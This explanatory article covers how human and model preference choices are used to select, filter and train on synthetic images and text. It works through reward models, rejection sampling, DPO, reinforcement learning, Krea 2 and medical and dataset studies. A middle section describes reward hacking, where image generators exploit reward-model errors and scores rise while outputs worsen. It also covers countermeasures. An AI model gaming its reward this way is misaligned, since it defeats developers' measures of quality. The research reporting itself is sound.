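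Selection can't add what the generator never produces, because p(x) × H(x) is zero whenever p(x) is. Rare samples are nearly as hard to add, since a rater can only pick images that are in the pool. If the generator draws the right number of fingers in only 1% of its images, a pool of four contains such an image about 4% of the time, so even with a perfect rater only about 4% of the selected images will have correct hands. A developer would need 69 candidates for an even chance of seeing one. This is why the error bounds of Aminian and colleagues depend on what they call coverage. When the rater always chooses the best image, coverage is one divided by the probability that the generator produces a best output, which gives 5 for the striking images and 100 for the correct hands. A better prompt or generator may help more than a larger pool.

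Selection raises the mean weight very little when the candidates have similar weights. Suppose the three kinds keep their shares but have weights of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.15. The mean weight is still 1.9, but a round with two candidates now raises it by only 0.004, compared with 0.27 before. Raters would do the same work for about one-sixtieth of the improvement.

RLHF has a similar weakness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to a generator's outputs, training on those scores improves the generator slowly, even if the reward model ranks the outputs accurately.

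The effect of selection depends on variety within each pool, not across the whole dataset. When all the candidates in a pool come from the same prompt, the formula applies to each prompt separately. A generator might draw excellent cats and terrible horses, but a rater who sees four cats and then four horses still picks one of each. The share of horses in the dataset stays the same, and the horses improve only if some of the four were better than others.

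## How do a few choices filter or steer millions of samples?

A reward model can score a million images, which is too many for people to look through. Developers can then use the scores to filter a dataset or change the generator.

### Fitting a reward model

To fit a reward model, developers calculate the probability that its current rewards give to each choice a rater made. They then take the negative logarithm:

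loss = −log P(winner over loser) = log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))).

This is the logistic loss. It is 0.69 when both samples have the same reward, 0.05 when the winner's reward is 3 higher, and 3.05 when the winner's reward is 3 lower. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes minimising this loss over a set of pairs as the standard way to train a reward model for images.

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of an image, whether it is vivid and whether it matches the prompt:

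r = a × vivid + b × match,

where each feature is 1 or 0. Raters prefer the vivid image in 73 of 100 pairs that differ only in vividness, and the matching image in 88 of 100 pairs that differ only in match. With a = 0, the average loss on the vividness pairs is 0.69. It falls to 0.58 at a = 1, but at a = 3 it rises to 0.86, because each of the 27 pairs in which the dull image won now costs 3.05. The best values are about a = 1 and b = 2.

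The model can now predict choices between images that nobody has compared. A dull image that matches the prompt has reward 2 and a vivid one that doesn't has reward 1, so the model predicts that raters would pick the dull image 73% of the time. Two hundred choices are enough to rank any number of images, as long as these two features capture what people care about.

Real reward models are neural networks, which developers fit in many small steps. Each pair changes the network in proportion to the probability the network had given to the sample the person rejected. A choice that the network gave a 5% chance therefore changes it 19 times as much as one it gave a 95% chance. A careless click can have a large effect if it contradicts a confident prediction.

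### Keeping everything above a threshold

The simplest use of a reward model is to score every sample and discard those below a cut-off. Schuhmann fitted the first LAION-Aesthetics predictor to 5,000 ratings of synthetic images. It was a linear model, like the weighted sum above. Its inputs were the numbers that CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, produces for each image. The developers used it to select 120 million images from the web, or 24,000 for each human rating.

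A second version used more ratings, and small shifts in its cut-off greatly changed how many images passed. Of 2.37 billion images with English captions, about half scored 4.5 or higher and a quarter scored 5 or higher. 12 million reached 6, and 625,000, about one in 3,800, reached 6.5. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the images scoring at least 5.

These scores predict ratings from 1 to 10, so a cut-off of 5 has a rough meaning. Rewards fitted to pairs have no such scale. If every pair compares two images made from the same prompt, adding 10 to the rewards of all horse images leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference in reward within each pair. The choices therefore don't determine whether a good horse should outscore a good cat, and a single threshold could remove most of the horses even if they are no worse than the other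 images. A developer can avoid this by keeping the highest-scoring samples for each prompt.

### Training on the best candidates

After rejection sampling, a developer can fine-tune the generator (train it further on a smaller dataset) using the best candidates. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods of training on preferences. Developers can apply it at several points in training, including after reinforcement learning.

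Meta used rejection sampling to train the *Llama 2* family of language models (2023). In the early rounds of preference training, it used only this method. Later it followed fine-tuning on the selected answers with reinforcement learning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and Meta trained the smaller models on its selected answers. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically drew between 10 and 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model and kept the one with the highest reward.

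*From Clicks to Preference* (2025) documents the step for a model that suggests queries to people using a chatbot. For each conversation, the steps were as follows:

1. The model generated 50 suggestions.
2. The reward model scored them all, and the developers sorted them from highest to lowest.
3. The developers removed duplicates, keeping the copy with the higher score.
4. They put the top three in the training set and fine-tuned the model on it.

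Removing duplicates prevents near-identical versions of one well-liked question from taking all three places. *Helios* (2025), a language model for the energy industry, follows a similar procedure. Its developers fitted a reward model with the logistic loss, ranked the candidate answers to each question, and trained on the top few for five passes through the data.

### Weighting samples instead of discarding them

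Rejection sampling treats the fourth-best of 50 suggestions the same as the worst. Reward-weighted likelihood keeps every sample but gives those with higher rewards more influence in training.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, used human feedback to make Stable Diffusion follow prompts such as "two green dogs in a city". They generated 27,528 images, and labellers marked each as good or bad depending on whether it matched its prompt. The generator was fairly good at colours, with 70% of images marked good, but only 34% had the right number of objects.

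The reward model was trained on these labels instead of pairs, by minimising the squared difference between its predicted reward and the label (1 for good, 0 for bad). Images marked good were also given altered prompts, such as "blue dog" for an image of a red dog, and the reward model had to identify the original prompt. This provided extra training without any extra human work.

To update the generator, they minimised

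average of (−reward × log probability of a generated image) + β × average of (−log probability of a real image).

In the first term, an image with reward 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with reward 0.1. If the generator could minimise this term perfectly, each image's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times its reward. If the weight were exp(r) instead, the distribution would match the one that raters following the Luce rule would produce with a very large pool, but weighting doesn't discard any samples.

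The second term keeps training the generator on a wider range of images, since a small set of generated dog images could otherwise narrow what it produces. The real images were the 625,000 from LAION-Aesthetics that a second reward model scored at 6.5 or higher, so that model also influenced the result.

Nine people compared each set of images from the tuned generator with a set from the original. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the tuned generator followed the prompt better. Image quality fell slightly, and Lee and colleagues warn that simpler fine-tuning on human feedback can reduce quality much more.

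### Learning directly from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the solution to the RLHF problem, in which each sample's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r / β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β × log(new probability of x / old probability of x) + a constant for the prompt.

The generator's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every sample, so DPO needs no separate reward model. DPO puts this reward into the logistic loss, where the constant cancels because both samples in a pair come from the same prompt. The developer then trains the generator to minimise that loss on the recorded choices.

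Suppose β is 1 and the generator initially gives the winner and the loser a probability of 1% each. The implied rewards are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the winner to 2% and lowers the loser to 0.5%, the reward gap becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39. The implied probability that a rater would pick the winner rises to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22.

*Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adapted DPO to diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise. Human evaluators preferred the tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL to the original 69% of the time, even though a second model refined the original's images. DPO also worked with preferences from an AI judge.

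### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces new samples throughout training and the reward model scores them. Fan, Watkins and colleagues proposed this for diffusion models in 2023, after researchers had tried simpler methods such as rejection sampling.

A common current version, GRPO, draws a group of samples for the same prompt and compares each sample's score with the group's average. Training makes samples above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If four images score 5, 4, 4 and 3, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. If all four score 4, their scores don't change the generator.

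The new samples let training continue beyond the original choices, but each sample is usually useful only for a short time, because its score relative to the group matters only for the generator that drew it. The methods therefore differ in whether they leave a dataset that another developer could use:

| Method | What happens to the samples | Reusable dataset | Changes the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
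| Threshold | Keep those above a cut-off | Yes | Only if someone trains it on them |
| Rejection sampling and fine-tuning | Keep the best for each prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-weighted likelihood | Keep all, with a weight for each | Yes, if the developer stores the weights | Yes |
| DPO | Learn from existing pairs | Only the pairs it started with | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Generate, score and usually discard | Usually none | Yes |

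After DPO or reinforcement learning, a developer can use the tuned model to generate a dataset. The samples reflect the raters' taste even if nobody selects among them.

### A current example: Krea 2

Krea is a company that develops image generators. In June 2026, Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, described how it combined several of these methods to train Krea 2. Krea bars AI-generated images from pretraining, the first and largest stage, but uses synthetic samples heavily later on. (Krea has since released Krea 3, a model for editing images.)

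Krea pretrained its image generator, fine-tuned it on a small set of attractive images, and then trained it on preferences. The preference training began with a large number of machine-made pairs. This approach was similar to delta learning, in which a model learns from the difference between a better and a worse sample, even if neither is especially good. Most pairs included at least one image from the model in training, so the comparisons covered the kinds of image it was producing.

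Krea first improved the model with a large number of machine-made pairs, then did the final calibration using only human choices. The annotators all worked in-house and knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

Krea found that DPO often widened the gap between winner and loser by making both less likely. The loss allows this. Lowering the winner from 1% to 0.5% and the loser from 1% to 0.125% gives the same gap of 1.39, and so the same loss of 0.22, as the earlier example, in which the winner rose to 2%. But the two images together lose almost 1.4 percentage points of probability, which must go to other images, including some that no rater has seen.

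Making both samples in a pair less likely helps if both are worse than what the generator normally produces. But many pairs contain a good winner, and making it less likely moves the generator away from good images. In Krea 2, this drift produced fine-grained visual artifacts late in training.

To reduce the drift, Krea uses a variant called STPO, which modifies DPO's formula and adds a second loss. Krea doesn't give its formula or any measurement of its effect. A simple way to do something similar is to add the winner's negative log probability to the loss. In the example, this term is 3.9 when the winner has a probability of 2% and 5.3 when it has 0.5%, so the two solutions no longer have the same loss.

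The last main stage was reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for aesthetics, following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural errors. The aesthetic reward had the most influence. To train it, Krea took an open model that reads both images and text and fine-tuned it on the preference data from the previous stage. The report doesn't specify whether that data included the machine-made pairs as well as the human choices.

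Krea considered two designs for the aesthetic reward. One was a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each image separately. The other was a pairwise judge, which compares two images and predicts which one people would prefer. A pairwise judge can reason about the comparison, but it may favour an image because of its position. It is also slower, since comparing every pair in a group of 16 images takes 120 judgments, while scoring them separately takes 16. Krea chose the Bradley–Terry model as the best compromise between quality and efficiency.

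It also dropped or gave less priority to prompts whose images all received similar scores, and to prompts that were consistently too easy or too hard.

### When a generator exploits its reward model

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, happens when a generator exploits the errors of its reward model. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for images as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse.

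The two-feature reward model from earlier can fail in this way. Raters saw only dull images, with vividness 0, and vivid ones, with vividness 1, so they never judged anything more vivid. Suppose the generator learns to produce garish images with vividness 4. The formula gives these images a reward of 4 even if they don't match the prompt, while an image with vividness 1 that does match gets 3.

Even random errors exaggerate the improvement. Suppose each score is the sample's true reward plus an error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of four candidates has an average score of 1.46, but its true reward averages only 0.73. For the best of 50, the figures are 3.18 and 1.59. Half of the apparent gain comes from error, but the samples still improve. They would get worse only if the reward model made larger errors on the unusual samples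 that the generator learns to produce.

Rejection sampling limits how far a generator can move from its original distribution in one round, because the KL divergence for the best of 30 candidates can't exceed 2.4. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer sets one, for example with a KL penalty or by stopping early.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with several rewards, including HPS, the reward model that Wu and colleagues built from their annotators' choices. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but the images became oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse.

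All the rewards Hong and colleagues tested led to distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of images in which people judged that one image had such errors and the other did not. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%), little better than chance, and an aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. These reward models could predict many ordinary preferences, but they gave the generator almost no training signal to avoid malformed bodies.

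Other experiments found the same pattern over time. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the reward used for training and a separate score, PickScore, rose together at first, but PickScore stalled or fell as training continued. The generator sometimes added people nobody had asked for and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a style. PickScore is itself a reward model, so its fall is only indirect evidence that people would have liked the images less.

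A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trained one on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, a widely used reward model, and the new model predicted human choices better than HPSv3 on all four benchmarks. But during reinforcement learning, its reward kept rising after other scores had peaked. The two reward models also pushed the generator in different directions, even though they were trained on the same choices.

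### Countermeasures

Developers often stop training when a separate score peaks, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that early stopping doesn't remove the cause. Developers can also collect new choices on the generator's latest output, to train the reward model on the generator's new errors. Meta trained better reward models for *Llama 2* as new batches of human choices arrived.

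Combining several rewards can help, because an image that exploits a flaw in one may score badly on another. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector that checked whether the requested objects were present. Training became more stable, but the images were still oversaturated and had structural errors, which neither reward reliably penalised.

They therefore built a reward specifically to penalize such errors. They used about 200 labelled images to refine the instructions for an existing model that reads images and text. The model then estimated the probability that an image was free of artifacts, and it scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding this reward to HPS during training raised the generator's realism score on WISE, a benchmark for image generators, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

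Even without the artifact reward, training on HPS improved realism on this benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45, so a generator can exploit its reward and still be better overall than it was before training.

Krea also trained a separate artifact reward for Krea 2. The company found that optimising only for aesthetics and prompt following could produce images that looked plausible at first but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. People notice these errors easily, but general-purpose AI judges often miss them.

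Another countermeasure is to replace a single overall score with a rubric, a set of specific questions. For "two green dogs in a city", a judge can check separately whether the image shows two dogs, whether they are green and whether they are in a city. Krea uses rubrics to score how well its images follow prompts. *AutoRubric-T2I* also uses them, because single-score reward models tend to favour bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures of people. In one of its examples, an image from a generator trained on HPSv3 received a high reward even though it missed details in the prompt.

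None of these checks prevents a generator from making the same good image repeatedly. Krea encountered this problem with its prompt expander, a separate language model that turns a user's short prompt into a detailed description for the image generator. Krea trained the expander partly on the rewards of the resulting images, which can lead a model to give everything one safe, high-scoring style.

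To prevent this, Krea added a reward for prompt expansions that led to visually different images within a group, as measured by an image-recognition network. Krea tried gradually reducing the reward's weight during training, but the images quickly became less varied once the weight was too small, so it kept the reward active throughout.

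## Does human selection make a better dataset?

The most direct test is to train the same kind of model on selected and unselected samples, then compare the results on real data. Higher reward scores aren't enough evidence, because a generator can raise them by exploiting its reward model's errors. Few researchers have run this test with human choices. The most complete one used microscope images of bone-marrow cells.

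### The bone-marrow study

Pathologists diagnose blood cancers partly by identifying the types of cell in a bone-marrow sample. Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, generated images that could train a program to identify these cells. They had 160 real images of each of 16 cell types, of which they used 128 per type to train a diffusion model and kept 32 for testing. The model produced 64-by-64-pixel images of whichever cell type they requested.

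Many of these images looked realistic but were biologically wrong. An expert pathologist judged 3,936 of the images on seven criteria: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm (the material around it), the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the chromatin pattern (chromatin is the DNA and proteins in the nucleus), inclusions, and granules. A band neutrophil, for instance, should have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus. An image that failed any criterion counted as implausible. To save time, the pathologist recorded only whether each image was plausible overall.

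Only 1,484 images, or 38%, passed. The pass rate ranged from 14% for basophils, a kind of white blood cell, to 55% for one kind of young red blood cell.

Sun and colleagues then trained a reward model on the verdicts and on the real images. They gave each real image a random cell type and marked it plausible only if the type happened to be right, which occurs one time in 16. The synthetic images taught the reward model to spot malformed cells, and the real ones taught it to spot well-formed cells with the wrong label. Finally, they fine-tuned the generator with reward-weighted likelihood. (The paper codes an implausible image as 1, so its formula as printed would reward the worst images. The results suggest that the actual training used the opposite sign.)

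### What the feedback improved

An expert pathologist judged 400 new images from the original generator and 400 from the fine-tuned one, with 25 of each cell type in each set. The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%. Every type improved, but basophils went from 16% to 100%, while monocytes reached only 40%.

Sun and colleagues also tested automatic feedback, in which a classifier trained to recognise cell types steered the generator towards images that matched the requested type. They compared the three sets of synthetic images with real ones on three measures. Each measure treats images as points and draws a ball around each point, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, for some small k.

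- Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall inside at least one real image's ball. It measures realism.
- Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one synthetic image's ball. It measures diversity.
- Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one synthetic image inside their own ball. It also measures diversity, but stray synthetic images affect it less. A stray image is far from its neighbours, so its ball is large and can take in many real images, which raises recall.

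A generator that made one perfect cell over and over would have a precision of 100% and a coverage close to zero.

To measure how useful each set was, they trained a cell-type classifier on it, using 128 images per type, and tested the classifier on the 512 held-out real images. They scored it with F1, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a type and what share of the cells of that type it finds.

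| Training images | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 68.1 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 74.8 | 43.9 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's feedback | 81.0 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Real | – | – | – | 79.0 |

The pathologist's feedback closed 83% of the gap in F1 between the original synthetic images and real ones, and automatic feedback closed 17%. Automatic feedback also reduced recall, perhaps because a classifier is most confident about typical cells. The pathologist only had to reject errors and could accept unusual cells if they were correct.

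About a quarter of the total gain in F1 came from the real images used to train the reward model, and these images needed no extra expert work. Without them, the pathologist's verdicts raised F1 to 71.8.

(The paper also reports accuracies of 95.2% for the original synthetic images and 97.4% for real ones, which makes the difference look small. These figures appear to treat each cell type as a separate yes-or-no question. A classifier that always answered "no" would already score 93.75%.)

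Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10% and 50% of the verdicts. All the classifier's scores rose with the number of verdicts, and even 10%, or about 394 images, made what they call a significant difference. They show this only in a graph, without exact numbers.

The feedback could also add a distinction missing from the original labels. The real dataset put band and segmented neutrophils in one category, although a high share of band neutrophils can indicate acute infection. After a pathologist labelled the two kinds separately, the fine-tuned generator could produce either on request.

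### How strong is the bone-marrow result?

The pathologist accepted 38% of the original generator's images during feedback collection but only 21% in the evaluation. The mix of cell types doesn't explain the drop, because weighting every type equally in the feedback set still gives 37%. The drop is also far too large to be chance in a sample of 400. For myelocytes, a type of immature white blood cell, the acceptance rate fell from 51% to 8%.

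Sun and colleagues don't comment on the difference. The standard for accepting images may have become stricter, which can easily happen when people judge them one at a time, or the generator may have run with different settings. The improvement is large either way, but its size is uncertain. Plausible images became 3.6 times as common if the starting point was 21%, or twice as common if it was 38%. The paper also doesn't say whether the pathologist knew which images came from the fine-tuned generator.

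The expert evaluation is also partly circular. The generator learned to satisfy a pathologist's verdicts, and a pathologist then judged its output in the same way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the higher score as a sign that the generator had learned the pathologist's preferences. The classifier test is better evidence because it used real cells whose types pathologists had agreed on.

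That test was small, with 512 images and one reported result per condition. The classifier trained on the pathologist-guided images found about 56 more cells than the one trained on the original synthetic images, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It found about 15 fewer than the one trained on real images, so that gap is much less certain.

The study's biggest omission is a condition that simply discarded the rejected images. It therefore shows that human verdicts can improve a generator, but not how well selecting from the generator's output would have worked. Direct selection would have needed more verdicts. At the first round's acceptance rates, collecting 128 plausible images of every type would take about 6,400 verdicts, including 945 for basophils. Sun and colleagues could also have used their reward model to filter the original generator's output, with no further human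 work. Without these comparisons, it is unclear whether the fine-tuning was necessary.

### Later medical studies

No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with experts judging the images. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly used other models as judges.

In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a dermatologist write a checklist for each of 20 skin conditions, covering the location, type, shape and size, colour, and texture of the lesions. GPT-4o, a model that reads text and images, rather than the dermatologist, then checked each synthetic image against the list. The researchers trained the generator on pairs of images with DPO, treating the image that met more criteria as the preferred one.

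Adding the resulting images to real ones raised a classifier's accuracy by 9.02%, and by 13.89% when it had only a few real examples to learn from. These gains combine the effects of the feedback and of having more training images. Dermatologists' scores for the images also rose as training went on, which is some separate evidence for the feedback.

*Optimizing 3D Diffusion Models for Medical Imaging via Multi-Scale Reward Learning* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It fine-tuned a generator of three-dimensional scans with a learned reward. One classifier trained only on real scans. Two others trained first on 2,000 synthetic scans per class, from either the original or the fine-tuned generator, and then on the real scans. The classifier that started with the fine-tuned generator's scans did best, so the reward helped beyond the effect of adding data, but the study involved no human choices.

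Choices between pairs don't always help. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adapting a generator to skin photographs, chest X-rays, breast tissue and images of the retina. For DPO, a medical model chose the better image in 1,024 pairs per dataset. DPO scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on real images on all four datasets, for example 0.331 against 0.376 on skin photographs. This may be because the two images in each pair came from the same generator with different random starting points, so the differences in many pairs may have been too small to learn much from.

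Chung and colleagues did better by training directly on four computed rewards, including how well the image matched a clinical checklist. This raised the score on skin photographs to 0.417. The score uses the same four criteria as the rewards, although a different model computes it, so it is partly circular, like the pathologist's evaluation. But the images also improved classifiers on all four datasets, and physicians who didn't know which method had produced each chest X-ray rated the new method's images higher.

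Human experts may also find it harder to catch errors as generators improve. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the images from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, as synthetic. But they mistook more than three-quarters of those from diffusion models for real photographs or altered versions of them, and more experienced doctors did no better. A synthetic image that passes for real may still be good training data, but if it contains a subtle error, experts are unlikely to filter it out.

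### SynthBio and WANLI

Two early text projects used people to check what a language model had written. Both produced better datasets than the ones they set out to improve on, but in both, people did much more than select samples.

*SynthBio* was designed as a cleaner test set for programs that turn a list of facts about a person into a short biography. The existing test set, WikiBio, pairs fact boxes from Wikipedia with text from the same articles, but the two often don't match. For SynthBio, a language model invented people and wrote 8,304 biographies of them. Reviewers discarded 43% as beyond repair and edited 97% of the rest.

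Raters found that the final biographies mentioned 86% of the listed facts, compared with 44% in WikiBio. The biographies scored 3.75 out of 4 for faithfulness to those facts, compared with 2.5 for WikiBio, and were equally fluent. Editing corrected errors that would have been harder to fix by discarding biographies. For instance, the share of biographies that mainly used they/them pronouns rose from 9% to 23%, partly because reviewers changed pronouns that didn't match the person's listed gender.

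Some errors remained after review. The biographies contained inconsistent pronouns even though reviewers had specific instructions to fix them. About 5% of the invented people had a doctorate, compared with 2% of the US population, and Western institutions and awards were too common. A reviewer who sees one biography at a time has no reason to reject one because its subject has a doctorate.

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built a training set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "1 percent of the seats were vacant" implies that 99 percent were occupied. They proceeded in four steps:

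1. They trained a model on MultiNLI, an existing dataset written by people, and found the examples on which its predictions changed most during training.
2. GPT-3, a language model, wrote new examples that followed the same patterns.
3. A program kept the half on which the trained model's predictions had varied most between saved versions of it.
4. Two workers reviewed each of the remaining 118,724 examples, gave it a label, and could revise or discard it.

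The workers discarded 9% of the examples and revised others, which make up 3.5% of the final dataset. A model trained on WANLI beat one trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside test sets, by about 2 to 29 percentage points, even though WANLI is a quarter of the size. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI lowered the scores on most of these tests.

This success is hard to credit to human selection, because the program discarded half the examples before anyone saw them, while people removed fewer than one in ten. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to rebuild the dataset leaving out each step in turn, so they don't know how much each one contributed.

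The workers' labels probably mattered more than their discards. The program had kept equal numbers of intended implications, contradictions and neutral pairs, but only 15% of the final examples were contradictions, so at most about two in five of the intended contradictions can have kept that label. Using GPT-3's intended labels would have left tens of thousands of examples mislabeled, however carefully people had picked the best-written ones.

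### Good questions can be too easy

Raters can also approve items that don't serve the dataset's purpose. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, studied this with two human-written reading tests for language models. CondaQA tests understanding of negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2024, write new questions for each, along with small edits to the questions or passages that test the same skill slightly differently.

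Sixteen language researchers then compared machine-written items with human-written ones and chose whichever better met the test's specification. They chose the machine-written version more often for five of the six kinds of item. The exception was a kind of edit that adds a reasoning step to DROP questions. When Gill and colleagues counted only machine-written items that both the researcher and one of the authors considered valid, the machine-written version was chosen more often for all six kinds.

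The machine-written tests were mostly easier. GPT-4o answered 69.8% of the original CondaQA questions correctly and 84.1% of the new ones. On DROP, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.3 on the original questions and 90.9 on the new ones. The new questions also changed the models' ranking. When models had to answer every version of a question correctly, Llama 3.3 came first of five on the original CondaQA and last on the machine-written one.

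Gill and colleagues suggest that the machine-written items won because they were simpler and followed the rules more closely. Human writers interpreted the rules more freely and added flourishes, which look like flaws in a side-by-side comparison but can make a question harder. Keeping the preferred item from every pair would therefore have tended to make the test easier.

Further human checking may have made this worse. Gill and colleagues kept a machine-written question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer. This rule removes ambiguous questions, but it can also remove clear questions that people find difficult.

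### When filtering brings no benefit

In *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of people to train a program that locates the body's joints. They filtered the pictures automatically, rejecting those that didn't match the task's descriptions or in which another program couldn't find enough joints. They set the thresholds using real photographs. Their system also lets people review doubtful pictures, but they didn't test that part.

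With 1,589 real photographs alone, the program scored 0.746 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding unfiltered synthetic pictures raised the score to 0.761, and adding filtered ones raised it to 0.753. Without any real photographs, the scores were 0.449 for unfiltered pictures and 0.430 for filtered ones.

These results don't show that filtering failed. The filtered and unfiltered pictures came from separate runs of the generator, one set of 518 and one of 479, and Shen and colleagues trained on each combination only once. They say the differences could easily be random and draw no conclusion about the filter. They write that a fair test would start with one pool of pictures and compare the filter's choices with a random selection of the same size.

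They point out that the program that checked for joints is a likely weakness. It belongs to the same family as the one they were training, so it may have kept the pictures that such programs already handle well. WANLI's filter instead kept the examples where its model's predictions were least certain.

### Judging samples one at a time

A sample's value for training also depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose question A alone would improve a model by 3 points, a near-copy of A alone would also improve it by 3, and question B alone would improve it by 2. Someone who picks two questions by scoring each separately will choose A and its copy. That pair would improve the model by only 3 points because the copy adds nothing new, while A and B together would improve it by 5.

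Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured this effect in language models. They scored a group of synthetic texts by training a model with and without the group and comparing the model's errors on a small reference set. They also scored each text separately and averaged the results. They built groups with nearly identical average scores but different mixtures of topics, and found that the groups' effects on training varied much more than their average scores did.

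Next they trained a small model on groups chosen by each method and tested it on eight tasks. On the three tasks where the model had to write its own answer, the group scores gave a 16.9% improvement over the starting model, compared with 6.3% for individual scores and 4.7% for random selection. On the five multiple-choice tasks, all three methods gave improvements of 3.8% to 4.8%.

The 16.9% depends heavily on one reading test, SQuAD, where group selection scored 16.2, individual scoring 10.3 and random selection 9.7. On the other two writing tasks, the gains were about 5%, 3% and 2%, in the same order. When the groups were twice as large, group selection lost its advantage on SQuAD, and the gains over all three tasks were 9% for group selection, 7% for random selection and 5% for individual scoring. The order of the methods is therefore less certain than the 16.9% suggests, although group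 selection came first overall with both group sizes.

In another experiment, Jiao and Xiong filled the pool with up to 50 rewritten versions of each web page. At the levels of rewriting used in practice, methods that scored each text separately did worse on the writing tasks than methods based on how texts related to one another. One method of the first kind chose high-scoring texts, but its selections were the least varied.

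All these scores were computed, so the study doesn't directly test human selection. But human raters also usually judge each sample without seeing the rest of the dataset.

### What separates successes from failures

No study has varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess. The clearest difference is how many bad samples the generator produces and whether raters can recognise them. The pathologist rejected 62% of the cell images for specific biological errors, so selection had a lot of room to improve the dataset. If a generator's errors are rare, or look right even to experts, raters can remove much less.

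Success also depends on whether raters judge samples by the qualities the dataset needs. The pathologist's criteria matched the task, because a cell with the wrong nucleus is bad training data for a program that has to recognise that nucleus. The researchers who compared reading questions judged how well each question followed the rules, but the test also needed to be difficult.

Sun and colleagues also fixed the number of images of each cell type in advance. If they had pooled all the accepted images, the most successful type would have been almost five times as common as basophils, because the generator drew it more reliably. Quotas are a simple way to keep selection from narrowing a dataset, but they only work for categories that someone thought to specify. SynthBio, for example, had equal quotas for eight occupations and still ended up with too many doctorates.

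Selected samples seem to work best alongside real data or after a model has learned from it. Sun and colleagues kept real images in the fine-tuning, and Shen and colleagues' program did poorly without real photographs. Krea 2's developers apply this most strictly. They built classifiers to keep AI-generated images out of pretraining, because Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion biased the model's output. They say synthetic images tend to be easier to learn, which limits how good the model can become, but they give no measurements to support this.

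Krea is also wary of selecting real images by predicted appeal during pretraining. An aesthetic filter may reject a photograph that was blurred deliberately. An ugly image can also be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because a model trained on examples of unwanted results is easier to steer away from them. Krea therefore uses quality scores in pretraining only to drop extremely poor images, not to show the model high-scoring ones more often, and leaves human choices between generated images until later.

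## When is a human rater worth the cost?

The pathologist in the bone-marrow study made almost 4,000 judgments of generated cells. A language model can compare two samples for about a cent, but using one saves money only if its choices improve the dataset nearly as much as a person's would.

### One budget, two kinds of data

Studies of human and machine choices usually compare equal numbers of samples, which ignores the difference in price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared the two at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on two tasks, answering people helpfully and summarising Reddit posts.

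The human data came from existing collections. The best one for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot answers under written guidelines. The summarisation data came from TL;DR, a 2020 collection of people's choices between summaries. To make the synthetic data, a small language model wrote conversations and posts, then two candidate answers or summaries for each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times in shuffled order, and the candidate it chose in the majority of comparisons won.

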